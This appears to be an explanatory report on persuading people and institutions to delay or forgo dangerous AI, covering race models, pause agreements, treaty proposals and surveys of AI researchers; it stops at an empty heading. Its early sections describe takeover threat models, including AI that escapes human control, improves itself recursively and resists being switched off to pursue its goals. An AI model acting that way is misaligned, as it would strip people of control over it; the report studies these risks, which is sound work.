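# Reducing AI existential risk by persuading people not to build dangerous AI

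## What these strategies are and the chain of effects they depend on

Non-technical interventions against AI catastrophe are efforts to lower the risk by changing what people and institutions do, rather than by designing safer systems. The most direct are attempts to persuade researchers, companies or governments to delay dangerous systems or not build them. Supporters worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. They think these systems could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

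### Why some people want dangerous AI left unbuilt

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of the field, describes two routes to disaster. On the gradual route, businesses and governments hand more and more decisions to AGIs because the machines make them better and more cheaply, until people can no longer take those decisions back. On the sudden route, people lose control within a few years, either because cheap hardware allows millions of copies to run at once or because AI systems help build more capable successors, which do the same in turn (recursive self-improvement). On either route, indifference to human survival would be enough to cause the harm, even without malice, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

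*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells a well-known illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent system tasked with maximising paperclip production has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interferes. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not solve the problem, because the system can never be quite certain of its count and so has reason to turn the planet into a counting machine.

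Many people reject this picture, some because they think AGI is far off and others because they see no reason why a machine would act against people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, discusses three objections common in the media, including the "distraction argument" that talk of extinction draws attention away from more immediate problems.

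Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI is built anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Most work on AI safety aims at the last two outcomes, especially at alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. The strategies in this report aim at the ban, or at a delay that leaves more time for alignment.

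The appeal of persuading people not to build dangerous AI depends heavily on how hard one thinks alignment is. One difficulty, according to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, is that a system smarter than its overseers may have faults too subtle for them to catch when they check its work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *The Problem*, goes much further and expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Someone who believes that will see little use in a slightly better safety technique, while people who think alignment is going tolerably well may see delay mainly as a drawback.

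### Who is to do what

"Slowing AI" covers several aims. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) includes slowing progress in general, shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting work on particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. If a system is intrinsically unsafe, the halt might be permanent. The table gives examples of each aim, organized by who would have to act. Most of the examples are Grace's, and a few are from Sotala and Yampolskiy.

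| Target | Abandon | Delay | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Refuse work on systems they judge too dangerous | Agree in advance when to pause a line of inquiry | Move from scaling up models to understanding them |
| Companies | Drop a type of system for good | Set shared conditions for holding back a release | Move investment towards safety |
| The public | Treat the building of such systems as shameful | Press for a pause | Back narrow medical AI over general systems |
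| Governments | Outlaw AGI | Limit computing power, vet risky projects | Fund research into safe designs |

An argument for one cell is often a poor argument for the cell next to it. A researcher who moves to safety work may stay at the same company and make its products more attractive. A limit on computing power slows both useful and dangerous projects. For this reason, *Slowing AI*, a series of posts, warns that some interventions would be bad and others great.

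### Relinquishment and its critics

Sotala and Yampolskiy class all such ideas as "societal proposals", which they separate from proposals to constrain an AGI from outside or to build safety into its design. Societal proposals range from doing nothing to relinquishment, which means permanently giving up the development of a technology. Intermediate proposals include fitting AGIs into existing law and markets, regulating research, and enhancing human abilities so that people can keep up.

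Sotala and Yampolskiy generally support regulation because an AGI arms race seems to them one of the worst possible scenarios. The schemes they collect include review boards modelled on those that oversee medical research, and a treaty obliging states to restrict research once experts find a "reasonable level of concern". They warn that such schemes could fail if one country stays outside, or if developers who think the fears overblown follow only the letter of the law. For regulation to work, they argue, it may not be enough to convince governments, and the much larger group of people working in the field may need to be persuaded too.

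The best-known modern advocate of relinquishment is Bill Joy, who argued for it in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000) when he was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He considered escape into space and defensive shields, found neither workable, and concluded that the only realistic course was "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous".

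Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The United States had recognised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder for commercial technologies than for military ones. He wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

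*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), published within weeks in reply to Joy, called his thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic. Sotala and Yampolskiy later concluded much the same, because nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI. They find the usual historical examples unconvincing. Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s but fought in the Second World War, and the world could drop the refrigerant gases called CFCs because reasonable alternatives existed. They also report an objection to Joy's own precedent, the renunciation of biological weapons. Countries that renounced these weapons kept their peaceful biotechnology, but with AGI there may be no clear line between the peaceful part and the dangerous part.

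These are strong arguments against permanent abandonment, but much weaker ones against delay. If Japan really did put firearms aside, it succeeded in delaying their use for a long time, even though it didn't give them up for good. Many present-day advocates would settle for a small fraction of that time.

### Making people comply and making them want to

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) also focuses on the grudging developer. Baum divides the ways of influencing AI developers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures constrain or reward developers regardless of what they want, through rules that forbid one design, for example, or money that favours another. Intrinsic measures make developers want to act safely. They include social norms within AI communities, messengers whom developers respect, messages framed to make safe work appealing, and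 stigma on work that endangers others.

Baum's main claim is that intrinsic factors can decide whether extrinsic measures succeed. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, even though the authorities rarely enforce them, because most owners accept the rule. An amendment to the American constitution banning flag burning might lead to more flag burning by turning the act into a protest against censorship. Similarly, AI engineers might comply with a pause under little inspection if they think it reasonable, but look for loopholes or jobs abroad if they take it as an insult. Intrinsic factors matter even more for extinction risks, because nobody would be left to impose penalties after an extinction.

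The evidence for the claim is indirect. Baum found little earlier research on promoting beneficial AI and borrowed examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. People expect a hypothetical ban on flag burning to cause a backlash, but no one has measured this effect. Baum gives good reason to study how AI developers react to pressure, but the example of the dog owners cannot show how developers will react.

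### How slowing AI became a respectable idea

For a long time, the people most worried about advanced AI hoped to build it themselves, safely. Burden et al. recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to create safe advanced AI, and that it later turned from hastening such systems to studying their dangers. According to Grace, not speeding AI up was a popular principle in these circles, but actively slowing it down was close to taboo. She found it odd that people who were willing to try designing a benevolent superintelligence thought coordination among existing people was hopelessly ambitious.

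The most serious objection Grace faced is the arms race argument that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will get there first. She answers with a simple game. Two players each hold ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player then does better by building, whatever the rival does. But if any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, each player's best move is to copy the other. When the rival holds back, building yields −1 on average and holding back yields 0. When the rival builds, building yields −6 on average and holding back yields −10.

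With the same payoffs and a chance *p* of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, against 0 for mutual restraint. Building when the other side also builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, against −10 for abstaining. So building is always the better choice when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and extinction is far worse than losing ten times the cost of a weapon. The game still shows that a contest need not be an arms race just because two sides can build. Whether it is one depends in part on how dangerous the players believe the technology is, and persuasion tries to change that belief.

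She also answers the objection that valuable technology is unstoppable, pointing out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills 500,000 people a year. She argues that worldwide coordination would not take a miracle, because much coordination needs no treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it does them no good, and few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they admire them, because it is not socially normal. She is not very worried about ignorant regulators, since obstructing something takes less understanding than running it well. Even one extra year, she argues, would allow more safety research and give politics and public opinion time to shift.

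Some objections remain. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that a campaign for regulation would fail and would also teach AI researchers to see safety advocates as enemies. She replies that the researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. Her reply is a fair answer to the charge of betrayal, but it does not show that the backlash would be small. She also leaves open whether fast progress now might be safer, for instance because it would be smoother or because safety research is most useful when dangerous systems are close. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown, but admits she has little evidence for this. She concludes that slowing AI is tentatively a good idea and certainly deserves thought.

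In 2023 the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, decided to put policy and communications ahead of research and work towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that the institute thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had opened up public discussion of extinction risk. *Slowing AI reading list*, however, reports finding little research on whether or how to slow AI, and no experts on the subject.

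### From an argument to a lower risk

Each of these efforts depends on a chain of effects. A message must reach someone, change what they believe and lead them to act. That action must change what a company does, and the company's change must slow the frontier of AI development and so lower the risk. An invented example shows where the chain can break.

A researcher works for a frontier developer, one of the companies or institutes training the most capable models of their time. She works on pre-training, the first and most computationally expensive stage of building a large model. A friend sends her a talk about the dangers of the next generation of systems. She may never open it. If she watches it, she may find it convincing, or she may dismiss it because she thinks the speaker has never trained a model. A campaigner can use audience figures to see how many people opened the talk, and surveys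 to find out what researchers like her believe. Finding out whether the talk changed their minds requires an experiment that compares people who saw it with similar people who did not.

Even if the researcher is convinced, she may keep doing the same work. Grace remarks that people often accept the argument without letting it affect what they do, and that many safety-minded people have gone to work on making AI more capable. The researcher might resign, stay because she thinks a cautious person in her job is better than an incautious one, or start a rival company to build the technology more responsibly. Opinion polls are of little help in judging how persuasion affects behavior. The useful evidence is the record of what AI workers have done, including those whom a warning inspired to build AI.

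If she resigns and her employer fills the post within a month with someone equally good, the company's conduct will hardly change. This problem is known as replaceability. Her resignation has a much larger effect if it persuades management to postpone a training run. The company delays of 2026 are evidence about this step, as are older cases of scientists who held back. But a delay at one company slows the frontier only if rivals don't release an equivalent model by the original date. The relevant measure is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if she had stayed. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers have to estimate it using formal models and comparisons with other companies.

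Even if frontier AI development slows, it may not become safer. Three extra months help if safety researchers or governments use them. They may do harm if unused chips and ideas pile up and allow faster progress later (an "overhang"), or if a less careful developer takes the lead. The evidence on this comes almost entirely from modelling and expert estimates.

The losses at each step multiply. If the talk reaches 1,000 researchers, a tenth of them come to believe it, a tenth of the believers resign, and others take over 80% of the work they gave up, the field loses the work of two people. These figures are invented, but they show why persuasion can do well in a study and still have almost no effect on the pace of AI.

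Campaigns aimed at the public can instead lead voters to press legislators for a law that binds AI companies, even if their engineers remain unconvinced. Disapproval can also spread without convincing everyone, since people sometimes enforce a norm mainly because they fear being shamed themselves. Both routes could affect many developers at once, and neither depends on one employee resigning. But they face the problem Baum raised, because engineers who never accepted the argument must still obey the rule.

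## Models of when one actor's restraint lowers the risk

The smallest act of restraint is one person leaving a job. Its direct effect on the pace of AI depends largely on replaceability, and a rough formula puts a size on it:

*slowdown = share of research labour withdrawn × share not replaced × effect of labour on output*

Economists call the last factor an elasticity. It is the percentage by which progress falls when research labour falls by 1%. Suppose 1% of the field's researchers resign, others take over 80% of their work, and the elasticity is 0.5. Progress then slows by 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. Over two years, that delays progress by about 18 hours.

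The true elasticity is uncertain. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits a standard economic model to five decades of AI research output and estimates an elasticity of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for computing power. At 0.8, the same resignations cause a delay of 28 hours. But a fifty-year average may not apply to a company whose experiments fill a data center. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that in frontier research, labour and computing power can largely replace each other under its baseline model, but hardly at all under a version that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second version is right and chips are the scarce input, a few resignations change very little.

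Researchers also duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, so that doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. By the same logic, losing a tenth of the effort slows progress by less than a tenth. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), human labour could remain a bottleneck if AI agents can help with only some parts of the research process. Researchers would then matter less and less if AI can already do their work, and more if it can't.

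The formula does not hold when the people who leave are hard to replace. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to stop superintelligence and estimate that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Some of them will be far harder to replace than others. Still, if 1% of researchers left, all of them average, and nobody replaced them, the delay over two years would be less than four days.

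If half the field left at once, they would be harder to replace than a few people leaving, because employers would be bidding for the same few candidates and a company that hired from a rival would only move the vacancy to the rival. With no replacement and an elasticity of 0.5, output would fall to about 71% of its former level (the square root of one half). After two years at that rate, the field would be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been.

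The formula also leaves out the other effects of a resignation, such as persuading colleagues or alarming a legislator, which matter a great deal in the dispute over whether worried employees should quit or stay. And if the researcher joins a competitor, the resignation may not remove any labour at all.

### Why persuading most developers may not be enough

Replaceability applies to companies too. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If persuasion cuts each developer's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 10%.

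Persuading most developers can therefore achieve very little. If the chance of building the system has fallen to 1% for each of nine developers but is 90% for the tenth, the chance that somebody builds it is 91%.

These figures assume that developers decide independently, but real companies read the same research and watch each other. If ten developers each had a 10% chance of going ahead and always made the same choice, the chance of at least one going ahead would be 10% rather than 65%. If each went ahead only when the others held back, that chance could approach 100%. A campaign that makes developers more likely to follow each other's restraint could lower the risk even if each one's own chance of going ahead stayed the same.

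*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that one actor can go ahead with a harmful action without greed or recklessness, even when everyone involved cares only about the common good. In its model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, an agent deciding alone wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. This happens even though no agent is biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

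One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done so but hadn't.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their evidence, demand a higher estimate before acting, or defer to a group decision such as a majority vote. In one version of the model, the best threshold for action rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four, on a scale where the typical error is 1.

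The curse is weaker when the agents are less naive. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of scientists who must each decide whether to publish a possibly dangerous paper. A rational scientist notices that her choice matters only if everyone else has stayed silent, which suggests they saw something she missed. If there are 15 scientists and each one's first impression is right 75% of the time, a scientist who favors publishing should do so with a probability of only about 15%. A harmful paper then comes out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone trusts their first impression. A majority vote would make the wrong decision less than 2% of the time.

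Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined putting the decision to a vote among everyone with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse could be real even if past societies needed more independent action than they got. I would give no weight to a record of survivable mistakes when judging a technology that could end human history, but the objection does count against conformity as a general rule.

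The curse also applies to restraint. When an outcome needs everyone's cooperation, a single agent can block it, so the agent with the most pessimistic view of the outcome decides whether it happens. The paper cites a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. Similarly, a single developer can block a pause that requires every developer's consent.

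### A race in which caution costs speed

Companies and states also want to build powerful AI first, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this affects safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so if it were 0.7, the chance of disaster would be 30%.

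A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to the team, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/*µ*. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The two effects balance at a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the case *µ* = 1, where dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

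| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and so does a larger *µ*, because cutting corners then gains a team relatively little. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', which surprised the authors. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

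More teams usually mean more danger, but they can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

In the two-team case at the top left, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If persuasion works on just one team and it secretly switches to full precautions, it wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls modestly, to 44%. If it commits publicly, in this model the risk falls much further, to roughly 12%, because the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82.

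This encouraging result depends on the rival understanding the danger and caring about it. All the teams in the model agree on the odds of disaster and have the same enmity. If the rival thinks the danger is imaginary, it has no reason to slow down when the pressure eases. The same assumption limits how well the model applies to a team dropping out. Going from five equally careful teams to four lowers the risk in most cases, but losing the only careful team might raise it. That worry is behind the arms race argument that Grace tried to answer.

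### When rivals would hold back out of self-interest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) compares three competing companies with and without a common rule. In its calibration, the companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months without the rule. A rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend that to 69 months, while restraint by one company alone would achieve much less.

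In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine whether companies could hold back together without government involvement. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a steady rate. Once the best AI gets ahead of the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens.

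The outcome depends on how large this risk is. If it is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but "pacing" is. In pacing, the leader moves ahead to a distance it finds acceptable, then stops until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and more patience about future profits both favor pacing.

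When the risk is in the middle range, convincing each company that the other will hold back might be enough to make it hold back too. At low risk this wouldn't work, because a company gains by racing even if its rival holds back. The model assumes that both companies know the true risk, so it leaves out persuasion about the danger itself, which mattered in Grace's arms race game.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowing about rivals usually adds to the danger. But Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. When companies can respond, seeing a rival's progress makes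 it safe to wait. Real developers do respond to each other, so I find Fudenberg and Koh's model the better guide on this point.

States face a similar choice. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their model has two states that each race or pause, and four quantities: the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning (*W*, from 0 to 1), the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence (*σ*), and the harm from losing control of it (*C*). A safe win is worth 1, so *C* = 2 means that losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and no chance if a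 pausing state wins.

Four situations can arise:

- In "Preemption", the cost of catastrophe is low enough that both states race.
- In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races.
- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause.

For two equally capable states with a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and that each pauses whatever the other does if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these values, pausing depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less certain to bring victory. Cutting the prize to 0.7 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

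Mutual restraint is harder to reach when one state is ahead. With the original values and a capability gap of 0.2, the leader prefers to pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, but the rival keeps racing until *C* is about 3.6. Between those two levels of *C*, a leader persuaded of the danger would stop alone.

In practice, a moratorium depends on the cost *C* as governments perceive it. People who think catastrophe would likely mean extinction may put *C* far above 9, where a moratorium should be easy, but the paper concedes that competition still dominates. It infers from open letters, polls and new government institutes that the perceived cost is rising, though these are weak evidence of what a president or a general secretary would do.

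The model also overstates the benefit of pausing. It assumes that a pause makes the eventual superintelligence perfectly safe and that a state that pauses can still win. If alignment remained unsolved at the end of the pause, pausing would be worth less than the formulas imply. The paper lists other simplifications, including that the game has only two players and that each chooses just once.

### How long a pause can last

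*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how restraint holds up over time, which a one-off game can't do. It follows a leading country and a follower six months behind it, month by month. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for picking up ideas from the leader.

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up if the leader stops. At the start, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by (1 + *u*)ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, where *u* is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. At a ratio of about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. If the follower copied nothing, it would take only as long as the original lead.

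In the model, if both countries agree to pause and the follower later cheats in secret, it catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 needs 8.61 months to catch up. One that starts at month 24 has four times its original research capacity and needs only 5.74 months. The same stock of unused chips is the reason for the worry about overhang.

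A shorter catch-up time leaves less time to discover cheating and respond, so the countries have to pay for closer monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them, which happens at month 18.9 in Gan's main example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the standard monitoring cost.

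These dates come from invented payoffs, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The payoffs also assume that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if what matters is reaching that milestone first.

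The model also estimates that unilateral restraint lowers risk more than the usual argument suggests. When both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, it falls to 29%, compared with 27% if both pause. The leader can therefore get most of the benefit of a 12-month joint pause alone, provided that it pauses for no longer than its lead allows. A joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

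But all of these figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its development safely, perhaps because it can then defend the world against the other's AI. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%, because the second country still finishes its own, less careful program. Whether the assumption is right is one of the most important disagreements about a pause, and it can't be settled with this model. The high starting risk is also an assumption, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

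Some kinds of restraint can increase the overall risk. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but when the follower races, the worldwide chance rises from 80% to 97%. The rule takes effect late, when AI is already very capable, so it gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage.

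### What agreements add to voluntary restraint

A company that wants to hold back without falling behind its rivals needs to know when they will hold back too. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett suggest tying pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop comparable work. They all resume only after the problem has been analyzed and adequate safeguards are in place.

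Agreeing on which test result would make them stop gives companies a shared threshold for stopping, which a general promise to be careful does not. They can do this without agreeing today on how dangerous AI will become. It also leaves less of the decision to the most optimistic developer.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, which differ in who can enforce it. A purely voluntary pause relies on public pressure. Under a contract between developers, a company that kept going would owe a penalty, though it might choose to pay. A single auditor could test every company's models and tell all of them when to stop, so competitors wouldn't have to deal with each other directly. The law could also require the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett think the auditor is close to the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and that legal requirements should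 follow eventually.

An agreement between competitors to stop work may break antitrust law, and independent commitments or an outside auditor might reduce that problem but not remove it. Developers could train a model to pass the tests. A company that is behind might welcome a false alarm that halts the leaders. False alarms also become more likely as the number of auditors grows, for the same reason that one of ten developers is likely to go ahead. The authors warn that under the voluntary version, one developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. They acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the benefits they expect.

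In 2023, they were not very worried that a pause would let China catch up, partly because they expected pauses to be short. Gan's results support that reasoning as long as the lead is real. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models, but that reason looks weaker now. By 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after only about six months of an American pause. Even a joint pause by the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last only a couple of years before somebody else reached the frontier.

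Their draft treaty is meant to close those gaps. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors runs above 10²². Several 2025 models already exceeded the upper limit. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and prohibit clusters of more than 16 of that period's top-end chips (about $500,000 worth) outside monitored sites. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take stronger steps to disrupt a project.

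The treaty would also restrict research, a step the authors call controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run could match one that used to take 243 times as much computing power, so limits on chips alone would gradually stop working. Few researchers are qualified to do this work, which makes each one harder to replace and also makes a ban easier to check through interviews and whistleblowers.

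The agreement depends on frontier AI continuing to need thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they say the political will doesn't exist and new ways of developing AI could undermine the agreement. They accept that it would mean giving up the American lead and some useful AI, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They think letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

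They also chose to let countries keep their chips, so Gan's clock would still be running. A government that withdrew might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but the authors judged that keeping today's AI in use was worth having less warning.

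## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Whether restraint makes sense in these models depends heavily on how dangerous the players think AI is. The largest body of evidence on what AI researchers think is a survey led by Katja Grace, who also made the case for slowing AI described earlier. She ran it for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods.

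In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean was 18.3%, and Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. AI Impacts ran this round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

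*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. In both rounds, Grace's team also asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The 2023 answers to this question come from The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*.

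| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean chance | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Prefer slower progress | about 35% | 34% |
| Prefer much slower progress | 5% | 9% |
| Prefer the current pace | 27% | 29% |

The median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, but the share who wanted slower progress hardly changed. Opinion probably changed less than the doubling suggests, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift can double the median. The mean rose by only two points. The group that wanted much slower progress nearly doubled, but overall these figures are little evidence that support for a slowdown rises automatically with concern.

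In the question about pace, respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the fear of losing a race, yet 34% of the 2024 respondents still wanted faster progress. Telling these people that rivals would slow down too is unlikely to persuade them. The 34% who wanted slower progress were endorsing a slowdown by everyone, and many of them might not want their own laboratory to slow down alone.

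A smaller poll from October 2026 found somewhat more support for slowing down. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping it. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 40% is about nine points either way. The poll also asked specifically about frontier systems, so it can't show that opinion has changed since 2024.

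In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about AI ethics and governance. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to other military work, particularly logistics. Weapons are easier to separate from peaceful work than AGI is, so opposition to weapons research is weak evidence that researchers would refuse to build AGI.

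### How much the wording matters

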